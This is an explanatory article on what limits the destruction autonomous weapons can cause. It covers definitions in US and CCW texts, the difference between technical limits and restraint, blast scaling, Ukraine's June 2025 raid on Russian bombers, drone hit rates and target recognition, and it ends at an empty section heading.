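# What Limits the Destruction Autonomous Weapons Can Cause on Land, at Sea and in Space

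## What is an autonomous weapon, and what counts as a limit?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple kinds, such as naval mines, for well over a century, and in recent decades have added missile-defence systems and missiles that home on enemy radars. Governments have argued for more than ten years over whether to restrict autonomous weapons, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Much of that argument concerns who is responsible for a death when no human picked the target. How much these weapons can destroy is a separate question, which depends partly on physics, engineering and the enemy, and partly on whether their owners are willing to use them fully.

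### Who selects the target

US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. According to Arab 48's news report *من يملك قرار القتل؟* (2026), it counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, the weapon can select targets and use force against them with no further human decision to attack. The operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains.

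Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software may find and track potential targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last stretch (terminal guidance), as long as the operator chooses the target. The directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group that an operator can select, but not a model of tank, so anyone who launches a weapon to attack whatever tanks of that model it finds has left the selection to the weapon.

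Whether a "fire and forget" missile counts as autonomous depends on how people use it as well as how it is built. After launch, the missile can home in on whatever its seeker detects. The US Department of Defense still classes it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only their chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. If a crew fired it into a crowded area without following those procedures, the missile would in effect select its own target.

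Soldiers and lawyers often describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. The second kind of weapon is still autonomous under the US definition. American officials call it "operator-supervised", and its operator should be able to halt an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether the operator can do so depends on how much time they have. A supervisor with three seconds to judge each incoming missile can do little more than leave the system running or switch it off.

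No definition of an autonomous weapon has full international agreement. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the approach that the United States and the ICRC share the "standard view". They find that many states, scholars and campaign groups also take this approach, but conclude that no view is yet broadly agreed. The closest to an agreed definition is the characterization of lethal autonomous weapons in a report that a CCW group of government experts adopted by consensus in September 2026. In a machine-made United Nations transcript of the final day's talks, the group's chair calls the text "a working characterization", and Türkiye's delegate accepts it on the understanding that it leaves future definitions open. The experts have two more years to work on an instrument, and states have not settled whether it will be legally binding.

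The experts' wording differs slightly from the American one. It covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Delegates had argued over the word "lethal" for some time. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the objection that lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon. Lundgren and Wood add that debris from an intercepted missile can kill people too, so the phrase excludes very little. The chair also stated for the record that the wording applies according to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. That would seem to include a weapon that could pick its own targets, even if its owner means to use it only against targets that people have chosen. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what the owner intends. The two texts agree on groups of targets, since the chair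 also distinguished a formation that soldiers have identified from a class of targets within which the system makes the choice.

Some definitions are narrower. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it owned no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition served a political aim and left out most of what people argue about. They also find the standard view too broad for many purposes, but breadth is useful in a question about damage, because an explosive charge breaks a hull in the same way whether a neural network or a spring set it off.

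### Remote control, artificial intelligence and swarms

People often confuse autonomy with other features of modern weapons. Remote control is the easiest to distinguish from it. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, another Arabic report, describes an armed drone that flies itself to its destination while a person watches the camera feed, picks the target and decides to fire. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, even though it flies itself, because a person picks the target.

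A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood count landmines, which contain none, among the weapons that the standard view covers. AI alone also does not make a weapon autonomous, because a drone that uses it only to navigate leaves the attack to its operator.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Ten drones that divide up a search area are a swarm even if a human must approve every attack. A single missile that homes on any radar of a certain type is autonomous, but it is not a swarm. A hundred drones launched together, each with its own pilot, are not a swarm either, because the drones don't coordinate with one another.

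The naval mine shows that autonomy is older than computers. During the Crimean War of the 1850s, Russia laid contact mines in the approaches to Kronstadt, the fortress that guarded St Petersburg. Sailors chose where and when to lay them. After that, any hull that struck a mine could set it off, whether it belonged to a British warship or a fishing boat, without anyone ashore making a decision. The mine fits the wording of the US definition, though some readers will object to the word "select" for a device whose only test is contact. The Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive, and a separate body of law governs them at sea. A moored mine is also limited because it cannot move to find ships.

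### Technical limits and restraint

Technical limits come from physics, engineering, production and enemy defences, and they apply whatever anyone intends. A drone can travel only so far before its battery runs flat, a factory can build only so many drones a month, and the defender shoots some of them down. Restraint limits destruction when people who could cause more choose not to, or obey an order not to. For example, a commander might keep half his missiles in store to avoid widening a war.

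The distinction between technical limits and restraint matters because they change in different ways, and a change in either could allow more damage. Engineers and manufacturers can shift some technical limits, usually over months or years, but others are fixed, such as the energy in a kilogram of a given explosive. A government can abandon restraint within hours. Some prohibitions in war have lasted for generations, but restraint holds only while people want it or fear the consequences of giving it up.

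Many real cases involve both technical limits and restraint. For example, a commander might not use an autonomous weapon because it mistakes too many lorries for tanks. His decision looks like restraint, but the error rate is a technical problem. One way to classify the limit is to ask whether he would use the weapon if the fault were repaired and his attitude stayed the same. If he would still hold back, the limit is restraint; if he would fire, it is fundamentally technical, and better software would remove it without anyone becoming more ruthless.

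Even this does not fully separate the two, because someone has to decide how many mistakes are too many. The US Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. A desperate commander may accept a higher error rate from the same weapon than one under less pressure.

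Limits that designers build into a weapon are similarly hard to classify. Suppose a company's software prevents a weapon from attacking outside a marked area. A soldier in the field may be unable to bypass this limit, so it constrains him as much as the battery's range does, but the company could remove it with an update. Such a limit counts as restraint, because it lasts only as long as the people who control the software want it to.

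Whether a limit is technical can also depend on the period considered. In the first week of a war, the number of drones in the depots is a technical limit. Over ten years, that number partly reflects what a parliament chose to buy, though the choice is more often about money than about sparing people.

### Counting the targets destroyed

A simple expression shows where each limit acts:

**expected targets destroyed = weapons launched × share that arrive × share that find a right target × share of hits that destroy it**

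"Expected" means the average over many attacks of the same kind. Each share counts only the weapons that got through the previous step. Military planners use a more detailed list of stages, the "kill chain", which Lundgren and Wood give as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The simpler expression used here still shows how losses at one step affect the later steps.

Weapons fail to arrive because they break down, the defender shoots them down, or jamming (radio interference) cuts them off from their operator or satellite navigation. The next share covers both finding a right target and hitting it. A right target is one that the attacker meant to attack and may lawfully attack, and correctly recognising an object is not always enough to establish this. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carried troops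 for a while and then returned to ordinary service. A weapon could identify the bus correctly and still hit a wrong target. The expression leaves out the damage from such mistakes, which must be counted separately. The last share is included because a hit may do only minor damage to the target.

One way the expression overstates the destruction is by counting two weapons that destroy the same tank as two targets. Suppose that ten weapons reach ten tanks, each weapon picks a tank at random, and every hit destroys its target. Each tank has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, probability of escaping all ten weapons, so the average loss is about 6.5 tanks, not 10. Perfectly coordinated weapons, as in an ideal swarm, could destroy all ten.

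Damage also depends on what each target holds. A tank has a crew of three or four, a large warship may carry several hundred people, and a parked drone carries nobody. An attacker can multiply the deaths by changing the target list, without improving the weapons.

Restraint affects every term. Commanders can limit how many weapons they launch and the people or things they target, and a single order can reduce the damage to nothing. They may also route weapons around a town, which exposes the weapons to defences for longer, so a smaller share arrive. Strict identification rules make a weapon reject doubtful targets, including some that were valid. A smaller warhead, chosen to spare nearby people and buildings, is less likely to destroy its target.

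### Finding the binding limit

The binding limit is the one whose removal would increase the damage most if all the other limits stayed in place.

In an invented example, a force owns 600 drones. Its commander allows 200 to be launched, and 20% of those arrive. Of the drones that arrive, 80% find and hit a correct target, and half of the hits destroy it. The table shows the effect of removing one limit at a time.

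| Limit lifted | Calculation | Expected targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 16 |
| Production: the stock doubles to 1,200 | 200 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 16 |
| Recognition: every drone that arrives finds and hits a right target | 200 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 | 20 |
| Warhead: every hit destroys | 200 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 | 32 |
| Restraint: the commander releases all 600 | 600 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 48 |
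| Defences and breakdowns: every drone arrives | 200 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 80 |

Perfect target recognition might take years of software work and would add four targets. Because the terms multiply, raising recognition from 80% to 100% multiplies the result by 1.25, while raising the share of drones that arrive from 20% to 100% multiplies it by five. Doubling the stock adds nothing, since the commander was not using all the drones he already had. The binding limit here is the share that arrive, which is a technical limit.

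A force's destructive capacity is the deaths and damage it could cause in a given time if used to the full. In the example, that capacity is 48 targets if the force launches its whole stock at once. The commander destroys only 16 because he shows restraint.

Removing one limit can make another binding. If every drone released reaches its target area, the force destroys 80 targets. Perfect recognition alone would then raise the figure to 100, a perfect warhead alone to 160, and releasing all 600 drones alone to 240. The binding limit is now the commander's order instead of the enemy's defences, even though the commander is no more cautious than before.

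The test has a weakness because lifting one limit can change another. If all 600 drones came at once, they might arrive faster than the defence could engage them, which is known as saturation. A larger share would then get through, and releasing the whole stock would destroy more than the 48 targets in the table.

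## How much can one weapon destroy?

Making a weapon autonomous adds no energy to its warhead. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 megajoules when it explodes, whether a pilot or a computer steered it to the target. Software can change where that energy lands: on the right vehicle instead of the wrong one, or on a fuel tank instead of a wingtip. In the expression for expected targets destroyed, this raises the share of weapons that find a right target and the share of hits that destroy it. The size of the charge still caps what the explosion itself can do. (In orbit the speed of a collision can do the damage without any explosive, but on land and at sea most of the energy comes from the warhead.)

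Published warhead weights run from a few kilograms to most of a tonne. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 was far above that range.

| Weapon | Warhead | Number with the energy of the Hiroshima bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Small piloted attack drone | about 3 kg | 5 million |
| Shahed-136, a long-range one-way drone | 50 kg (90 kg in some Russian versions) | 300,000 (167,000) |
| Drone boat: Magura V5 | up to 300 kg | 50,000 |
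| Drone boat: Sea Baby | up to 850 kg | 18,000 |
| Heavy torpedo: Mk 48 | 295 kg | 51,000 |
| Hiroshima bomb | equal to about 15 kilotons (15 million kg) of TNT | 1 |

The small drone's figure matches Russian models that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says carry three-kilogram warheads. The U.S. Navy lists the torpedo's total weight as 3,744 pounds, including a 650-pound warhead. The last column treats each kilogram of warhead as a kilogram of TNT, which is a rough approximation because part of a warhead is casing and many military explosives are stronger than TNT.

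Chemical explosives that are stronger than TNT are stronger only by tens of per cent, so a much bigger chemical explosion needs a much heavier charge and a bigger weapon to carry it. Engineers are unlikely to raise this limit. The Hiroshima bomb was not bound by it because it split uranium atoms, and it weighed only about 4.4 tonnes. A nuclear payload would add as much destructive power to a weapon with a human pilot as to an autonomous one.

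### Payload, range and endurance

An aircraft can lift a limited weight, which its structure, explosive, and fuel or battery must share, so carrying more explosive usually reduces its range. Centrum.cz's *Putinovy bombardéry mizí rychleji, než ukazovaly západní odhady*, a Czech report, describes a Ukrainian drone with a payload of 25 to 60 kg and a range of up to 2,000 km. The drone presumably cannot carry its heaviest payload over its longest range. A larger airframe can carry more explosive farther, but it costs more. The Shahed-131 weighs 135 kg and carries a 15 kg warhead about 900 km, while the Shahed-136 weighs 200 kg and carries a 50 kg warhead up to 2,500 km.

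Small attack drones have a much shorter reach. Most are FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Euromaidan Press' *Meet First Contact’s Osa* (2025) gives the maker's figures for one Ukrainian model: a payload of up to 3.3 kg, 15 minutes in the air and a top speed of about 150 km/h. Even if the drone could achieve all three figures at once, which is unlikely, it would travel less than 40 km. By comparison, a Shahed-136 covering its full range at top speed would fly for more than 13 hours.

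Much of the difference comes from the energy source. Petrol holds about 46 megajoules per kilogram, and a lithium battery holds less than one. A small petrol engine wastes perhaps three-quarters of its fuel's energy and an electric motor wastes little, but petrol still delivers more than ten times as much useful work per kilogram. An aircraft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, but not as it drains a battery.

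Rotors make the problem worse because a drone that hangs from them must spend power just to stay up, while a drone with wings gets its lift from moving forward. The power needed to hover grows with total weight raised to the exponent 1.5, so a drone twice as heavy needs about 2.8 times as much. Extra batteries therefore add less and less flying time, and past a certain point they shorten the flight. Better batteries would help, but slowly. If the energy they store per kilogram rose by 5% a year, it would take 14 years to double.

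Armed forces can get around small drones' short range by using another vehicle to carry them close to their targets. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian carrier drone, the RD-8, that carries two FPV drones and has a reported communications range of 150 km. The two warheads together weigh six kilograms, about an eighth as much as a Shahed's, because most of the carrier's payload is the FPV drones themselves. Inside Unmanned Systems, a trade publication, calls getting small drones to distant targets a "delivery" problem and says that more advanced software will not remove it.

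Boats face an easier trade-off between payload and range because water supports their weight without engine power. A Magura V5 weighs less than a tonne, can carry up to 300 kg of explosive, and has a published range of up to 800 km.

### How blast grows with the charge

A charge ten times as heavy does not wreck ten times the area. Its energy spreads through a volume of air, most of it above the ground, where there is nothing to destroy. Suppose that a charge raises the air to some damaging pressure out to a radius of 10 metres. To reach the same pressure out to 20 metres, the blast has to fill a volume eight times as large, which takes about eight times the explosive. This is the cube-root law of blast:

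**radius of a given pressure ∝ (charge)^(1/3)**

**area inside that radius ∝ (charge)^(2/3)**

Making a charge eight times as large thus doubles the radius and quadruples the area. If an attacker instead splits one charge into eight equal parts and explodes them far apart, each part covers a quarter of the original area, and together they cover twice the original area. In general, splitting a charge into N equal parts multiplies the total area by the cube root of N.

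The Hiroshima bomb's yield of 15 kilotons equals the energy of 300,000 Shahed-sized warheads of 50 kg each. Blast radius grows with the cube root of energy, so the bomb produces a given pressure at about 67 times the radius of one warhead, and covers about 4,500 times the area. By this idealised measure, 4,500 warheads would match the bomb's blast area. They would contain 225 tonnes of explosive instead of the 15,000 tonnes needed to match its energy, but each would need its own airframe and engine and would have to reach its target.

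That number should be lower, because a nuclear explosion puts much of its energy into heat and radiation and produces only about as much air blast as half its rated weight of TNT. In 1968 the Canadian, American and British governments set off 500 short tons of TNT on the Canadian prairie to reproduce the blast of a one-kiloton nuclear weapon. Counting the Hiroshima bomb as 7.5 kilotons of TNT for blast lowers the equivalent to about 2,800 charges.

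Other corrections raise the number, probably by more. The cube-root law applies to time as well as distance, so at the same pressure the blast from a 50 kg charge lasts about 1/67 as long as the blast from the large explosion. If the pulse from the large explosion lasted two-thirds of a second, the pulse from the small one would last a hundredth of a second. A wall that the longer pulse would knock over may survive the shorter one, so the small charge destroys such a wall only within a smaller radius than a calculation from pressure alone would give.

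The calculation also assumes that the small blasts fit together perfectly. Circles must overlap to cover a surface, so even in the best arrangement the blasts' combined area must be 21% larger than the target's. If the blasts are scattered at random and their combined area equals the target's, they leave about 37% of it untouched, and covering 95% takes three times as many blasts.

Blast caused only part of the damage at Hiroshima. The flash of heat started fires over a wide area at once, and these merged into a firestorm. Small explosive charges produce no comparable flash and no nuclear radiation, although radiation's share of the deaths at Hiroshima is easy to overestimate. According to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, people near enough to receive a lethal dose were more likely to be killed outright by blast or heat. Radiation sickness was still common among survivors.

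### Precision in place of explosive power

Comparing areas makes sense for an attack on a city, but most attacks are on single objects. Under the cube-root law, a weapon that explodes ten times closer to its target needs only a thousandth of the charge to produce the same pressure there. Three kilograms of explosive at one metre produce roughly the same pressure as three tonnes at ten metres. Guidance that removes most of a weapon's miss distance can therefore replace a much heavier load of explosive.

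An explosive charge of a few kilograms in the right place can kill a person or disable a vehicle. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributes up to 80% of casualties along the front lines in Ukraine to FPV drones and other shorter-range one-way drones. Inside Unmanned Systems gives an estimated 70% for piloted FPV drones alone. Because Ukraine and Russia use very large numbers of these drones, neither figure shows that one drone does much damage. Whether such numbers could amount to a weapon of mass destruction depends on far more than the charge each drone carries.

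A small charge can also release energy that the target already holds. In a fuel depot or a loaded aircraft, the warhead may only have to start a fire. Jet fuel contains about ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, though it burns more slowly and needs oxygen from the air. One tonne of jet fuel holds more than 3,000 times the energy of a three-kilogram charge.

Precision helps much less against a massive target that contains nothing to ignite. A concrete bunker or a large bridge pier can absorb a well-placed three-kilogram charge with little damage, so warhead weight is again likely to be the limiting factor.

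### Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small FPV drones that trucks had carried close to them. The targets were mainly the long-range bombers that Russia uses to launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the British defence-intelligence company Janes, gives the Ukrainian figure of 117 drones and lists five intended bases, one of which was not hit because the drones meant for it blew up on the way.

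The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them beyond repair. Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images from before and after, and could confirm only 12 aircraft destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. It listed another two as damaged and eight as possibly damaged. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, gives the same list of destroyed aircraft, along with an estimate by American officials of "around 10". Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported a NATO estimate of 10 to 13.

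Much of the disagreement concerns the difference between hitting an aircraft and destroying it. *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that Ukrainian government sources later spoke of 41 aircraft hit and "at least 13" destroyed. The second figure is close to what outside analysts found. The Insider's *Less than half of Russia’s prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers* reports that a newer satellite analysis by the Ukrainian project AviVector also puts Tu-95MS losses in the raid at seven.

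Estimates of the cost are much further apart. Ukraine claimed more than $7 billion. Russia's defence ministry put the damage to aircraft at two billion roubles, about $26.7 million, according to Actualno's *Русия разкри цената на щетите от украинската операция "Паяжина"*, a Bulgarian report relaying The Insider. Russia stopped building the Tu-95MS in the early 1990s, so it has no current replacement price, and the number of aircraft destroyed is a better measure than their value.

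Even the confirmed losses are large for the amount of explosive used. Euromaidan Press reports that the drones were probably the Osa model. If all 117 carried the Osa's full payload of 3.3 kg, the payloads together weighed less than 390 kg, under half the charge of one Sea Baby. That is roughly ten drones and 32 kg of payload for each aircraft destroyed.

Burning fuel helps to explain the result. Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) describes how fire could destroy an aircraft, or make it very hard to repair, even when the explosion did not. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* likewise attributes the damage to precise hits on flammable parts, although it repeats the claim of more than 40 aircraft without questioning it. But a precise hit did not always cause clear damage. Video from the Olenya base showed drones landing on two Tu-22M3 bombers,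 yet Janes could list them only as possibly damaged.

The raid is better evidence for precision than for autonomy. Janes judges that human pilots probably steered the drones on the final approach. The Security Service of Ukraine says that some drones lost their signal and used AI to follow a preplanned route to a specific target. If people had already picked that target, the drone was semi-autonomous under the American definition. CSIS finds no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously. Software that could find the same weak points without a pilot would allow the same accuracy where drones have no signal.

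The bombers were also unusually easy to destroy because they were large, parked and full of flammable material. Russia has since moved nearly all its serviceable Tu-95MS to a base about 6,000 km from Ukraine. AviVector judged that 24 of the 55 Russia owned before the full-scale invasion were still operational in October 2026. Ukrainian military intelligence had put the number at 38 in August, according to Centrum.cz, and the losses between the two dates are too few to explain the difference.

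## Why do drones and robots on land not hit more?

Few targets on land are as easy to find and hit as a parked bomber. Most are smaller, and many move, hide under trees or resemble something harmless. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) cites Ukrainian operators' estimates that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed on only 10–15% of their missions, and that even highly skilled pilots typically succeed on 30–50%.

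Enemy jamming and gunfire cause many of the failures, but others happen because the attack itself is difficult. A drone has to navigate to the right area, search it, recognise a target, avoid its own side's troops and strike. Software can now do some of these tasks, but in most attacks a person still does the rest.

### Navigation and search

Jamming often blocks satellite navigation near the front, so some drones find their way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Ukrainian military intelligence believes the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can do this. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes the drone's camera, a 128-gigabyte drive for the pictures, and a downward-pointing laser sensor that may help to match the shape of the terrain. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones use similar software, and CSIS reports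 that their planned routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints.

Navigating by camera depends on landmarks. Drones made by Skydio, an American company, could at first navigate this way only below about 30 metres, because their cameras saw too few distinct features from higher up. Better software raised the limit to 300 metres. Snow, fog and darkness can still hide the landmarks shown in a drone's stored pictures. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone, reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Software flies part of its route, but CSIS found in 2025 that operators still flew most of the final approach by hand.

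In a piloted attack, a separate reconnaissance drone usually finds the target first. A weapon that has to find its own target must search with its own camera before its battery runs out, and a wider view shows each target in less detail. Suppose the camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. At a distance of one kilometre, the picture covers a strip about 1,150 metres wide, so a six-metre vehicle is only about ten pixels long. At 300 metres, the vehicle is about 33 pixels long. A lens that covers only 20 degrees would also show the vehicle about 33 pixels long at one kilometre, but the drone would then search less than a third of the width.

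CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 150 km/h covers 300 metres in about seven seconds and a kilometre in 24, so recognising a target from farther away gives it more time to correct its course.

### Recognition

Developers train recognition software on large numbers of labelled pictures. The software then looks for objects in the camera image and estimates each one's category. ZIR, a Ukrainian system about as big as a bar of soap, has categories for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery, air defences, armoured vehicles and tanks. Its maker says it can lock on to a target from one kilometre away.

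Such software works well in controlled conditions but less well in war, according to CSIS. Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce what cameras can see, and dense city streets confuse both software and trained operators. Both armies also use camouflage and decoys such as inflatable tanks, so a drone can fly and steer perfectly and still be wasted on a fake target.

CSIS says AI can spot decoys and camouflage that fool people, but it also lists both among the main obstacles to recognition. Both claims may be true at different times. Developers can retrain the software on pictures of a known decoy, and it will work until the enemy builds a different one. Recognition is an unusual technical limit because the defender keeps changing the problem engineers have to solve.

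Unfamiliar scenes cause similar trouble even when nobody is trying to deceive the software. In 2022 a team that now belongs to Ukraine's defence ministry trained software to find Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. After Russian forces left northern Ukraine, the team had to analyse drone video instead, which showed vehicles from other angles, at other sizes and often less clearly. The earlier models became much less useful. The team now tests new models on pictures that were not in the training data, including tanks in bushes or under anti-drone nets. It has also found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, do better than one large model.

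Even accurate target-recognition software produces many false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of the tanks it sees and wrongly flags only 2% of everything else. If a drone flies over ten tanks and 1,000 other objects, the software will flag 9.5 tanks and 20 other objects on average, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be wrong. Halving the false-alarm rate would still leave slightly more wrong alarms than right ones. A person who checks each alarm can reject most of the mistakes, so software that is unfit to choose targets alone may still be useful to a pilot.

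Software that recognises a tank correctly may still be unable to tell whose it is. Russia and Ukraine both use tanks of Soviet design, and Long War Journal notes that soldiers on both sides often drive civilian vehicles. Ukraine's battlefield-management system, Delta, combines reports from many sources on a shared map. CSIS's 2026 analysis *Defining Autonomy* lists identifying friend and foe among Delta's functions. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive updates from that map, so it may arrive with outdated information about where each side's forces are.

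### What terminal guidance changes

Terminal guidance avoids most of these problems by leaving the choice of target to a person. In a typical attack, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen and then marks it. The software tracks the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that costs $50–100.

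Pilots need the help because the radio link is slow and easily interrupted. Delays of two to three seconds are common, in which time a lorry at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, when the pilot needs it most. A drone that has already locked on to its target no longer needs the link.

CSIS found that this kind of guidance raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. On average, the number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate.

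| How the drone reaches its target | Hit rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV mission, by operators' estimates | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| CSIS's baseline without terminal guidance | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

These averages roughly match CSIS's statement that one or two drones can often do what would otherwise take eight or nine. CSIS also says that guided strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a rise from 20% to 70 or 80%, but a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. A highly skilled pilot's success rate would rise by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7.

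The evidence behind these rates is fairly weak. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. Interviews cannot show what would have happened if the same crews had attacked the same targets without the equipment. Units might save guided drones for clear days or for large vehicles that are easy to track. The rates also depend on whether a drone that crashes on the way counts as a failure. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the rates in 2026, but it took them from the same CSIS report. An improvement is believable because the software removes known causes of failure, but its exact size is uncertain.

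Even when guidance software raises the hit rate, destruction may rise by less. CSIS reports that guided drones strike within a "reasonable radius", so they are likely to hit a tank but may miss its weakest point. Suppose an expert pilot hits 40% of the time and destroys the tank with 60% of those hits, while drones guided by software hit 75% of the time but destroy the tank with 35% of those hits. Per 100 drones, the pilot would destroy 24 tanks and the software-guided drones about 26. The software's main advantage may be that it lets a beginner match the expert. CSIS says that soldiers can learn to use such systems in 30 minutes to a day.

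If the 70–80% hit rate is right, better terminal guidance would add little, since raising the rate from 75% to 100% would increase hits by only a third. The main limit would then be something else, perhaps how many drones reach the area or how many targets reconnaissance can find.

In 2024, however, few drones had AI guidance. Ukraine built nearly two million drones that year and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Breaking Defense (2025), a news site, reported an estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half of a fixed number of drones became four times as likely to hit, there would be only 2.5 times as many hits, so a twelvefold increase would also require almost five times as many drones.

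The Council on Foreign Relations attributes up to 80% of casualties along the front lines to drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. These figures measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. If drones flew 80 of every 100 missions and injured one person on 15% of them, while each of the other 20 missions injured one person, drones would cause 12 of the 32 injuries, or about 38%. With other assumptions, their share could exceed 80%. Neither figure measures what autonomous weapons can do, because people choose the targets in most of these attacks.

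### Which drones choose their own targets?

News reports often describe drones with terminal guidance as if they chose their own targets. Ukraine uses the American-made Hornet drone against targets well behind the front. A company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt makes it. TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date* gives a price of $5,000, a payload of 5 kg and a range of 200 km.

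*„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, an article from the Romanian outlet Digi24 that relays New York Times reporting, describes an attack with the same company's smaller Bumblebee drone. A Ukrainian pilot selected a building where Russian drone operators were sheltering and pressed a button. He then lost contact with the drone, which continued and hit the building. Ordinary drones had failed twice against the same target because of Russian jamming. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone inside. The attack was semi-autonomous because the pilot had picked the target.

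Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) quotes a Russian drone designer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, as saying that the Hornet runs preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition instead of "smart AI". He is not a neutral source, and whether the Hornet is autonomous depends on whether a person or the drone selects the target, not on how sophisticated its software is.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, shows that terminal guidance needs little software. After an operator marks a target, the drone follows it as a moving patch that stands out from the background. The standard version does not classify the object, so it cannot tell a tank from a bus. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, reports about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025.

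The V2U is probably different. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Russia first used it in combat that February. By mid-May, Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day. Long War Journal notes that an operator could also fly the drone by watching its video over a mobile-phone network.

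Later versions seem to have lost that option. According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have steered them or chosen a new target for them in flight. The stronger evidence that the V2U is autonomous is that it carries a capable computer and a neural network trained to find vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. The lack of a radio link is not enough by itself, since an old cruise missile can also fly to preset coordinates without one.

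Evidence from the V2U's behaviour is less certain. In May 2025, seven V2Us attacked near a parcel depot and a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. CSIS says they left a planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled together and then attacked. V2Us still had modems at the time, so an operator might have directed the attack. The drones had coloured markings on their wings, which may have helped them recognise one another and fly as a swarm, but CSIS calls this an inference.

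Kateryna Bondar wrote or co-wrote three CSIS publications that seem to contradict each other on autonomy in Ukraine. The 2025 report on Ukraine found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". The April 2026 report on Russia concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, the V2U. *Defining Autonomy*, published a few months later, first says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and then says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

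Part of the explanation is that Ukraine recovered the V2Us that had no modems after the first report came out. The rest is that the definitions differ. CSIS defines end-to-end autonomy as a machine receiving a goal, planning its own route, finding and identifying a target, and deciding how to strike it. The US definition is less demanding, so a V2U could meet it even if a person planned its route.

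### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

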